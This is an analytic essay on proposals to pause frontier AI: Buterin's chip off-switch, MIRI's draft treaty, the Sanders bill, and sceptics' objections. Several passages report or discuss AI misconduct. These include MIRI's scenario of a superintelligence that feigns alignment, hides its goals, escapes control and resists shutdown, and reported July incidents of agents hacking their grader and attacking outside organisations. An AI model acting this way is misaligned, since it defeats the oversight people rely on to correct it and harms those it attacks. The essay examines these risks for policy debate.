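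Evasion is a harder problem, because it gives a bigger advantage the deeper the cut. A government that secretly kept 5 percent of the world's compute in a hidden data centre would not normally be ahead of the largest companies, but during a 95 percent cut it would own about half of the AI compute still running. Buterin argues that reducing compute by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide whether people win or lose against a runaway AI system, even if some chips escape. This is persuasive when the danger is an AI system spread across thousands of ordinary data centres, but less so when it is one determined state. A state that expects its rivals to cheat also has a reason to cheat first.

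Another risk is that whoever controls the switch could stop a large part of the world economy, or threaten to. Requiring three signatures makes it harder to keep chips running illicitly through a pause, since a thief would have to steal all three keys. But it also makes it easier to stop every chip, since a government would only have to bully one of the three bodies into withholding its signature. Buterin's all-or-nothing rule discourages this, because the government's own chips would stop too. The deterrent is weak for a country with few AI chips, which would lose little, and for one with a hidden supply, which might gain a great deal.

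Buterin's post sets no test for when to use the switch beyond "warning signs". Because the chips need all three bodies' signatures to run, the body that worries most would in effect decide when a pause starts and ends. Someone who fears a late pause more than a needless one might welcome that. But a needless pause would be expensive, and governments might respond by removing the switch.

### Whether anyone could build it now

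Engineers have designed most of the parts. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a chip with thousands of independent "security blocks", each of which checks for a valid licence. Anyone trying to use the chip without permission would have to defeat a very large number of blocks instead of one component. The blocks use standard circuit parts, so manufacturers could make them with existing processes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses both chips that report their location and chips that work only with a licence, but treats licensing as a future option for governments if the risks warranted it.

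Petrie's design differs from Buterin's in tying each licence to a particular device. The device generates a random number that a new licence has to match, which stops the owner from reusing an old one. This is a sound defence, but whoever issues the licences could then favour some owners over others. Buterin's universal signature rules that out, but it would need another protection against reuse, such as a date on each signature and a clock in each chip that the owner cannot turn back. Petrie's version may therefore be more secure but also easier to use selectively, which is what Buterin most wants to avoid.

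Chips already sold are the largest practical obstacle, because Buterin's signature scheme covers only new hardware. If every new industrial chip contained a switch and total capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the setback formula implies that old chips would make up 10 percent of capacity after about 1.9 years and 1 percent after about 3.9. Even if manufacturers began in January 2027, which is unrealistically early, this method could not cut capacity by 90 percent until the end of 2028, or by 99 percent until late 2030. The wait would be shorter if owners scrapped old chips and longer if they hoarded them.

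*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on the forum LessWrong, offers a partial way round this. It outlines a system for checking how data centres use their compute that their owners could add to existing equipment. The system leaves out data centres that inspectors do not know about, a problem the draft's author considers more political than technical. It would also verify what chips are doing without switching them off.

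Nobody has such tools ready. David (in Somerville) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (1 December 2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. The legal groundwork is missing too. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, found the infrastructure for large training runs "largely unregulated" and proposed a global "Compute Pause Button" that would restrict access to compute to block the training of dangerously powerful systems. A government that wanted a soft pause this winter could only use the law to order companies to cut the power, with the risk of exemptions that Buterin designed his scheme to avoid.

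### Data centres and concentrated power

In January 2025 Buterin supported the soft pause only if liability would not be enough. He has since concluded that working towards a pause button would be more useful than a more popular idea, a moratorium on new data centres. He saw some value in the moratorium because he thinks slowing down is good, but noted the objection that developers could easily get around it.

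A moratorium on new data centres burdens developers immediately, whether or not a dangerous system ever appears, and leaves existing data centres running. A pause button should burden developers little until someone uses it, and would then also apply to existing data centres, once they had the right chips. The weakness of Buterin's preference for the button is that it would take years to put in place, while local officials can refuse a building permit tomorrow.

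Buterin seems to want both a slower data-centre race and the option of a temporary cut in computing power. Francis (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, reported on 9 November that he backed slowing the race. The article is mainly about the falling price of AI-related cryptocurrencies, but the position it reports fits what he had said about the moratorium. Ten days later, Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, argued that American voters want a pause on AI itself and that stopping AI requires targeting chips rather than data centres. David Krueger is an AI researcher who founded the campaign group Evitable. Buterin would also target chips, but would hold the measure in reserve.

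Buterin's fear of concentrated power shaped much of the proposal. He criticised export controls, which deny advanced chips to rival countries, for their philosophy of "we trust our side, but not the other side". He also thought it risky for the United States to race to a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits. If the world has to restrict compute, he wants the restriction to apply equally to everyone. Amodei's version of pacing would probably not meet this standard, since it is meant to keep democracies ahead of China.

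Buterin returned to the subject on 28 November in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander's defence of "Plan C", under which safety-minded companies race ahead and pause only near the end. He objects that Plan C amounts to the same thing as cruder calls for American dominance, because both assume that "we are the good guys" and should therefore go faster. He sympathises with laboratories in China and elsewhere that release open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and run. If AI turns out to be as important as the industrial revolution, he finds it natural to want everyone to share it rather than let a small group in one country decide who gets access. He says he has only "medium confidence" in these views.

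EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) lists split model weights among Buterin's remedies. Presumably, several parties would each hold part of a model, so none could run it alone. That would apply the principle behind the three signatures to the models themselves. He also wants wider defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026).

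Open-weight models could weaken a soft pause, however. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so they could keep running it, and perhaps improving it, on whatever hardware remained available after the cut. The better the published models become, the more anyone could do with the remaining 1 to 10 percent of compute. Buterin sees a similar problem even without open weights. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now, so he calls both liability and the pause button "temporary stopgaps". He thinks safety must eventually come from defences that still work when everyone has a powerful model, and that a pause is worthwhile only if people use it to build those defences.

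## The case for stopping frontier development now

Buterin would use his switch only after a dangerous AI system gave some warning sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on alignment for two decades, think a clear warning may never come, and they want governments to stop frontier development now. In their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence will kill everyone if developers build it with anything like today's techniques and understanding. In *The Problem*, a shorter statement of the same case, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments act aggressively and soon.

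### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the claim that AI will keep improving after it reaches human ability. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from scratch and surpassed every human player in three days. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can enlarge an AI system by adding processors. An AI system that could do AI research could also improve itself. Go is a favourable example because it has exact rules and a program can practise against itself, while much of science depends on slow experiments. MIRI accepts that experiments would hold a superintelligence back, but the claim only requires AI to get well past human ability, at whatever speed.

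MIRI next claims that a superintelligence would behave as if it had goals, meaning that it would keep changing the world in ways that lead to a particular outcome. It would not need humanlike desires to do this. The chess program Stockfish behaves this way on a small scale when it finds a new plan after an opponent blocks its old one. Any AI system that can finish long and difficult projects needs the same persistence. People who try to shut down such a system or change its goal are obstacles to that goal, whatever it is.

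The third premise is that the goals would be the wrong ones. Developers train a modern AI system until its outputs score well, rather than writing a goal into it, and they cannot reliably tell what it has learned to pursue. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected people for reproduction but gave them a taste for sugar. That taste led to good nutrition until people invented junk food. The agent that learned to go to a spot rather than seek a coin failed in the same way on a small scale. Tests cannot rule out this failure in a superintelligence, because the systems tested have no chance of seizing power, and a system that does have a chance faces a different choice. Developers would therefore have to succeed on what MIRI calls "the first critical try".

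Finally, MIRI argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be fatal. It reasons that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and no rivals, and people use resources and might build a competing AI. MIRI imagines a superintelligence as being at least as capable as a nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than ordinary people, and so do about two centuries of thinking a week. It does not expect trade to protect people either, because a superintelligence could stop needing human work, as people stopped needing horses' work once they had cars.

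None of the four premises is about models in use today, so showing that no current model could kill everyone doesn't refute any of them. But the premises don't quite establish that development should stop now. If there were going to be a reliable warning before anyone built a system that would kill everyone, developers could continue until it came. The case for stopping now therefore also needs the claim that nobody can count on such a warning.

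### Why a later threshold might not work

MIRI's governance researchers defend that claim in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), the report that contains their draft treaty. They argue that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so a threshold set by today's tests could turn out to be too high. Stopping after someone has trained a dangerous model is also harder than stopping before. Governments would then have to control how people use the model as well as what they train, and by that time there would be more chips to find and perhaps secret state data centres.

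The other difficulty is that nobody may survive the first serious failure. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI with the Apollo programme. The Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, but NASA's engineers understood their rocket well enough to trace the probable cause. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers mostly retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what inside the model caused it.

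Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AI systems will fail in public first, but they doubt that people will draw the right lesson from those failures. An AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so the early signs may look minor. A real disaster might even speed up development. For example, if terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend itself.

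*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that a useful warning must, among other things, come early enough, surprise people, be clearly the work of AI, and turn people against further development. A pandemic made with AI's help would be horrifying, but AI's role might be hard to prove, since scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and people would want AI to help find a cure. AI's part in a cyberattack on the power grid would be easier to trace, but governments would probably respond by buying AI defences. The post concludes that there may well be no warning that prompts an adequate response. These assessments are the judgments of people who already favour a halt. The post also leaves AI systems that begin to act entirely on their own for later research, although that is the kind of event closest to OpenAI's July incident.

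The July incident is the best test so far of whether failures by weaker systems can change minds. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 that humanity had met earlier warning signs with "a collective shrug". A year later, the incident became one of Amodei's two reasons for pacing, and it featured in Senator Bernie Sanders's announcement of a bill to ban superintelligence. Such failures can therefore change minds, but they have not yet produced anything like the halt MIRI wants. OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August.

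### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft would create a coalition of states led by the United States and China. It limits the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train a model, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets out:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Inspectors must approve and monitor it |
| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
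| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 operations | Prohibited |

These limits are well below the frontier. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and about 30 models had passed that mark by 2025. The draft would allow people to keep using DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, but would prohibit training another model on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

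The limit would soon lose its effect on its own, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year, according to an estimate Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 operations would match today's runs of 10^25 after about 2.1 years (ln 10 / ln 3). The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into more efficient AI chips. It exempts narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the limit effective.

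Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or the equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. A well-funded university laboratory owns about that many. Members could impose sanctions on a state or group that tried to build superintelligence anyway and, as a last resort, launch cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

The halt has no end date and could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a record of success over many years and agree on which methods work, and once a cautious, globally monitored project exists to continue development. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a response to the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, Yudkowsky (2023) argued that this was far too short and that making superintelligence safe could easily take 30 years or more.

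MIRI does not expect governments to sign the current draft. It describes a route to agreement that starts with both countries tracking their AI chips and promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. Its most urgent request in *The Problem* is for an "off switch", meaning the hardware records, monitored sites and chain of command that governments would need to shut down frontier projects. Buterin wants similar equipment.

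PauseAI, a campaign group that Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, holds protests for a similar halt. It wants an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to make them safe and keep them under democratic control. An international agency would then decide which large training runs could go ahead.

### A resignation at Anthropic

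Some of MIRI's premises also have support from inside the companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that he also predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and acquire real power. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

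Much of this criticism is about how two companies behave, and they could answer it by behaving better. MIRI's objection goes further because it thinks no developer, however careful, is ready to build superintelligence. Two of Coxon's colleagues came closer to that view. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that researchers have only methods that can "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour.

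Hubinger's percentage is a personal guess, like the others in this debate. The remark about the missing plan is better evidence, because Hubinger is in a position to know and the admission embarrasses an employer that was about to sell shares to the public. The remark supports MIRI's third premise, at least for the methods that exist now. But it does not show that a plan cannot be developed, and both researchers were still working at Anthropic when they wrote.

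### The Sanders bill

In March 2026 Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. On 23 September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act to restrict AI itself. Sanders said that anyone racing towards a cliff should not "just ease up on the gas pedal".

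The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the ban covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The pause covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, ten times MIRI's limit. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

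The definition matters because the penalties include up to 20 years in prison and, for companies, a "corporate death penalty". The sponsors' earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the ban to AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Today's frontier models arguably do that already. The wording Stan reports is narrower, but courts would still have to decide what counts as a domain and when a system outperforms people in most of them.

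The pause would end once the department was staffed and the rules were written, whether or not anyone had learned to control more capable models. A willing government could do both within a year or two, but a hostile Congress could keep the pause going for years by refusing to fund the department. MIRI's draft at least ties the end of its halt to progress on alignment.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present path. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of September 2026, which had failed to agree on much milder rules. If it does not pass before that Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have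 to reintroduce it. The bill would apply only in the United States, though it also directs the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

### How much the conclusion depends on every premise

When an argument depends on several uncertain premises, they are less likely to all be true than any one of them alone. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025), a review of the book, makes a version of this objection in its title. If each of MIRI's four premises has an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8^4, or about 41 percent. To reach the 90 percent that MIRI's research leaders estimate, each premise would need a probability of about 97 percent, which is a lot of confidence to have in any claim about a kind of system that nobody has built.

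Scher and colleagues reply that governments need not be nearly so sure, because even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They point out that nuclear power regulators take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Four premises yield 10 percent if each has a probability of only about 56 percent. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim in the book's title than against the policy it proposes. To reject a halt on these grounds, a critic would have to think that at least one premise is fairly unlikely, that a halt would do little good, or that it would bring comparable dangers.

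The case for stopping now assumes that developers will get little practice before the first attempt at alignment that has to succeed. A commenter on *The Problem* suggested that researchers might have three years to work with AI systems of nearly human ability before any became clearly superintelligent, and judged that this would make a takeover about a third as likely. Researchers could use those systems to speed up alignment work. Scher and colleagues answer that the early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that those strong enough may not be trustworthy. Neither side has much evidence, because this period hasn't happened yet. But even a third of MIRI's 90 percent estimate is 30 percent, so the objection would weaken the case for a halt only for someone who started with a much lower estimate.

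People can also support a halt without accepting the third premise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, objects to any plan in which AI systems, even well-meaning ones, end up in charge. He considers every other plan he knows of at least as doomed, except not building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also expect a halt to help against mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

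### Whether cooperative models count against the theory

Early writers on AI risk worried that a machine would take a badly worded wish literally, because human values are too complicated to specify. Large language models turned out to be much better at understanding what people want than many of those writers had expected. By 2023, GPT-4 usually understood what people meant and handled most everyday moral distinctions about as well as an ordinary adult. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic say more powerful models also tend to follow users' intentions better, although the consequences can be worse when they don't.

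MIRI answers that understanding human values is different from having them. A model can pass an ethics test because its training rewarded passing. *The Problem* compares such a model to a tiger that has learned to avoid punishment by not eating its trainer, but does not care whether the trainer lives. A superintelligence with bad goals would also have strong reason to behave well until it could defeat humans.

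This is a fair reply, but MIRI also cites models that lie to users and cheat on tasks as evidence that training does not produce trustworthy agents. If bad behaviour makes that theory more probable, good behaviour must make it at least a little less probable. Good behaviour is real evidence about a model's aims if the model could not keep up a deception, but much weaker evidence if it could deceive its testers. Today's cooperative models are therefore some reason to doubt MIRI's near-certainty, but cooperation becomes weaker evidence as models become more capable.

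### Whether a temporary ban could become permanent

Some moratoriums end quickly. Biologists who suspended certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974 soon resumed them under safety rules. But after the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut its oldest reactors for three months and then decided to abandon nuclear power.

MIRI's reasoning makes it hard to see how a halt on AI would end. If a superintelligence might act friendly until it could take over, no test of its behaviour could prove it safe, and the argument for starting the halt would still apply decades later. The draft's proposed conditions partly avoid this problem because they concern the whole research field rather than a single model, but they still require experts to agree, which might never happen.

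A long halt could also need more and more policing. If algorithms kept improving despite the restrictions, people could eventually train dangerous models on home computers. Scher and colleagues write that monitoring home computers would be morally undesirable and might not be possible, so they would rather restrict the research of a few thousand or tens of thousands of specialists. Critics fear that governments determined to prevent a catastrophe would end up watching everyone.

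Scher and colleagues respond that the present path carries a greater risk of tyranny, because an aligned superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This will persuade readers who think alignment might succeed, but it is hard to reconcile with MIRI's main argument, in which the developers lose control and die with everyone else.

A permanent ban might fit the definition of an existential catastrophe if humanity's long-term prospects depended on superintelligence. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that medical research could continue with help from narrow AI. That would reduce the benefits lost during a halt, but it would not ensure that the halt ends. The draft agreement provides for a review conference every three years and lets a member leave with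 12 months' notice, during which the other members may act to ensure it cannot pursue superintelligence. Fundamental changes need the agreement of both the United States and China. If a conference failed to agree on anything, the halt would continue. If the agreement instead expired unless its members renewed it, the halt would not continue by default, but a single government could end it by refusing to renew.

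## The case against a coordinated slowdown

Opponents of a coordinated slowdown make two different arguments. Some, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, doubt that AI is on a path to anything like human extinction. Others, including Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, can accept that there is some danger but trust companies' own interests to contain it, so they see no need for rivals to slow down together. Better evidence of danger might persuade Pinker, but it would not by itself persuade Zuckerberg, who could reply that it gives companies even more reason to be careful.

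### Pinker and Alexander on extinction

Scott Alexander, whose "Plan C" Buterin criticised, is a psychiatrist who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI pretends to be aligned, brings peace and cures for most diseases, and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker has long ridiculed such stories, and on 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, arguing that staged debates reward clever retorts over truth, but he stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous".

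In the letter's first argument, Pinker says that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity of power that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it needs knowledge about the world that it can get only by observation and experiment.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs no theory of intelligence to predict that AI will at some point overtake people. He argues that GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be smarter still. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has given a good reason why it should do so just below human ability. He adds that abilities tend to rise together. The models that translate best also write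 the best sonnets and forecast politics best, often without special training in those skills, and psychologists have found similar patterns in humans and rats.

He also argues that Pinker's past doubts about AI progress count against his judgment. In 2022, when models could not reliably add one trophy to two, Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome such failures, and in 2023 he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could do the addition, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

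Alexander clearly makes the stronger case about progress. But Pinker's point about experiments still holds, because mathematicians don't need a laboratory. A computer can check a proof, but only a trial can show whether a new drug or biological weapon works. This limits how quickly a superintelligence could become dangerous in the physical world, but it is a weaker reason to think that one never could.

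Pinker also objects that intelligence does not bring a desire for power. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that people associate the two because both evolved in the same species. In a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in the forum discussion *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, he mocked the idea that a tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters there replied that a machine needs no such lust, since power helps with almost any goal. According to Robbins's satirical scorecard, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), Alexander answers that a machine can acquire goals its builders never intended. OpenAI's agents gave an example in July when they tried to hack the grader that scored them. This shows that unintended goals do occur, but not that they would lead to an attempt to take over.

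In their later exchange, Pinker and Alexander also disagreed about who would hold power. As Robbins summarises it, Pinker is reassured that AI systems run on chips that people make and electricity that people generate, while Alexander expects people to hand control to the machines. They disagree about human behaviour, and a company's ability to unplug its own servers does not settle the question, because somebody has to notice the danger in time and be willing to switch off a system that customers depend on.

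### The six-step chain

Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, his long rejoinder of 23 November, challenges Alexander's estimate that the chance of AI wiping out humanity lies between one in five and one in three. He argues that extinction would require six things:

1. Someone builds a truly superhuman AI system that can invent exotic weapons.
2. It adopts the goal of killing everyone, perhaps as a step towards something else.
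3. It hides this goal from its engineers and escapes their control.
4. It obtains the physical means to kill more than 8 billion people, including those on islands and submarines.
5. It overcomes governments, armies, defensive AI systems and everyone else who wants to live.
6. It carries out the whole plan in an unpredictable world without a fatal mistake.

Each of the six steps would need a probability of about 82 percent for the total to reach 30 percent, since 0.82^6 is roughly 0.30. Pinker considers 82 percent absurdly high for such events, and he calls estimates like Alexander's "moods with decimal points".

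The arithmetic is right, but the steps are closely related. An AI system capable enough to satisfy the first condition would also be unusually good at hiding its plans and overcoming human resistance. If the first step has a 50 percent chance, and each later step has a 90 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is 0.5 × 0.9^5, or about 30 percent. If every step has a 50 percent chance, the total is about 1.6 percent. The result depends almost entirely on how much the early steps would make the later ones easier, which nobody knows.

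The chain also covers only extinction by deliberate killing. An existential catastrophe could instead be a permanent loss of human control over the future, which would not require an AI system to kill everyone. Pinker's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust any single story, including the detailed one in *AI 2027*, but a weaker reason to dismiss existential risk as a whole.

This year's events have not changed Pinker's basic position. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, already quoted him accusing the doomsayers of piling up "one dubious assumption after another". He says AI has real dangers but thinks talk of doom may be counterproductive.

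In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) thinks an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal shows that the real danger is mundane, and that AI companies make it worse by fixating on a coming machine god. This view has some merit, because a company that spends its time on distant scenarios can neglect ordinary security. But worrying about those scenarios can also lead a company to do ordinary security work. Anthropic, which fears far greater harms than a breached portal, has fixed thousands of ordinary security flaws this autumn.

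### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for doubt in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI will change the world profoundly but over decades, roughly as electricity and the internet did. A laboratory breakthrough has to become a useful product, and organisations then have to change how they work. Factory owners took about 40 years to get much benefit from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their factories. Hospitals and other places where mistakes can kill people have good reason to adopt AI even more slowly.

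Slow adoption is also a safeguard. An AI system will normally have to prove itself on smaller tasks before anyone gives it control of something important, and many dangerous faults should show up during those tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rather make society more resilient, for instance through better computer security, than restrict who may build powerful models. They worry that such restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies.

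The thesis is more convincing about the economy than about the incidents of 2026. Slow adoption protects a hospital from an AI system it has not bought, but not from somebody else's agent. OpenAI's agents were able to attack Hugging Face in July without Hugging Face having to adopt them. AI companies also adopt their own models fastest, and can use them for AI research long before outside customers see them.

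In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed their disagreement with several *AI 2027* authors in a joint statement of common ground for the magazine Asterisk. Both sides agreed that alignment was unsolved, and that a strong form of artificial general intelligence would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They still disagree mainly about whether it will arrive soon. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, still counted Narayanan among the "responsible" sceptics, who acknowledge AI's rapid progress but doubt that superintelligence is imminent.

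### LeCun's view

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, does not share their alarm. He has argued for years that large language models will not reach human-level intelligence however large they become, because they learn mostly from text and lack a good model of the physical world. He founded AMI Labs to build systems that would instead predict the consequences of their actions before choosing one. Newport similarly argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that OpenAI and Anthropic are unable to create superintelligence.

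LeCun wants to build human-level AI, and thinks engineers can make it safe by designing it to pursue objectives that people choose, within limits it cannot override. He often compares this to the jet engine, which engineers made reliable by refining it over decades. If his design works, it could address MIRI's worry that developers cannot tell what goals a trained system has learned. But it would bring back the older problem of choosing the right objectives, and nobody has tested the design on a system powerful enough to be dangerous.

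The past year has weakened LeCun's view of language models more than his view of safety. Williams notes that a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that these systems are close to a dead end, although a proof is little evidence of how well they grasp the physical world. LeCun's low estimate of the danger appears unchanged, judging by the list that Axios published in September 2026.

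Williams sympathises with the sceptics but thinks their best arguments concern speed and scale. The pessimists could still be right about the direction of AI even if it improves itself more slowly than they expect and superintelligence is patchier and less powerful. Forecasting records give this view some support. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong track records gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. Sceptics whose case depends on AI staying weak therefore have less reason for confidence than they did in 2022, although predicting capabilities correctly doesn't make someone right about extinction.

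### Zuckerberg's argument from liability

By 16 September, four days after Amodei's essay, the Associated Press's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported a split over a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg opposes one, arguing that a company that may have to compensate people hurt by its AI system already has a reason to test its models and hold back any that are too dangerous. It can do this without an agreement among rivals. His argument fits his fear of centralisation, since an agreement among the leading companies could strengthen their position.

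For many harms, liability gives a company the same financial reason to prevent damage as society has, because the company expects to pay for all of it. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the customer knows whom to sue and the company can afford to pay. Some companies can pay even very large bills. BP survived the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which cost it roughly $65 billion.

The incentive weakens once the harm exceeds what the company could pay. If a disaster has probability *p* and would cause harm *H*, society's expected loss is *p* × *H*. But a company with assets *A* can lose no more than it owns:

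company's expected loss = *p* × min(*H*, *A*)

If a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage with its next model, society's expected loss is $100 billion, but the company's is only $10 billion because it can't lose more than it is worth. Spending $20 billion on safety to remove the risk would therefore greatly benefit society but leave shareholders worse off. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It can leave victims without full compensation. After the asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, a trust paid many of its victims only a fraction of the value of their claims.

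| Harm | Who could sue | Could the company pay? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a customer's files | The customer | Yes |
| Agents break into another company | That company, if it traces the attack | Usually |
| A botnet causes hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Millions of victims, who might struggle to prove whose agents did it | Perhaps only in part |
| Terrorists start a pandemic with a model's help | Victims' families, if they can prove that the model made a difference | Almost certainly not in full |
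| Human extinction | Nobody | No |

Even when a defendant can pay, some harms are spread so thinly that no victim has much reason to sue. If AI-written fraud makes everyone a little less willing to trust their email, the total cost could be huge while each person's share is a few dollars. Class actions, in which many people sue together, help when one company is plainly responsible, but much less when dozens of models contribute to the problem.

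Governments can extend the reach of liability. American law requires the owners of nuclear power stations to carry insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion. But the law caps the owners' liability beyond that, and it does not rely on lawsuits for safety, since a federal regulator also licenses and inspects every plant. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making AI companies pay extra damages for small accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. If an incident that did $10 million of damage had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10 trillion, the extra damages would be $10 billion. This would attach some financial penalty to near misses like OpenAI's in July, but courts would have to estimate probabilities that experts cannot agree on.

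Zuckerberg could rightly answer that company heads don't want to die either, so they need no lawsuit to make them fear extinction. But each decides with rivals in mind. A company that stops while its competitors continue loses revenue and removes only its own share of the danger, so it may reasonably carry on even if everyone would prefer that all of them stopped. Coordination is meant to solve this problem, and stronger liability doesn't solve it. Liability and a slowdown are also compatible. Buterin would begin with liability, while Amodei wants companies to remain liable under any new law.

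### Huang on market forces

Huang trusts market forces to make AI safer, because businesses will not pay for a system that leaks their data or wrecks their computers. Developers that neglect safety should therefore lose customers to safer competitors. In *'All Together Now' in AI*, Parekh (2026), who agrees with Huang, dates Huang's dissent to two days before Amodei's essay, so Huang was responding to the general alarm of that week and could not have taken Amodei's three-step plan into account.

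Amodei also relies on market pressure when he hopes that a "Race to the Top" will spread good practices. Markets reward safety when buyers can see it and would suffer without it. But the organisations that OpenAI's agents attacked in July were not choosing between AI models, and no customer inspects a model that a company is still using privately to build its successor. In both cases, the people at risk cannot press the company to be safer by refusing to buy. Customers also reward speed and ability, which can conflict with caution.

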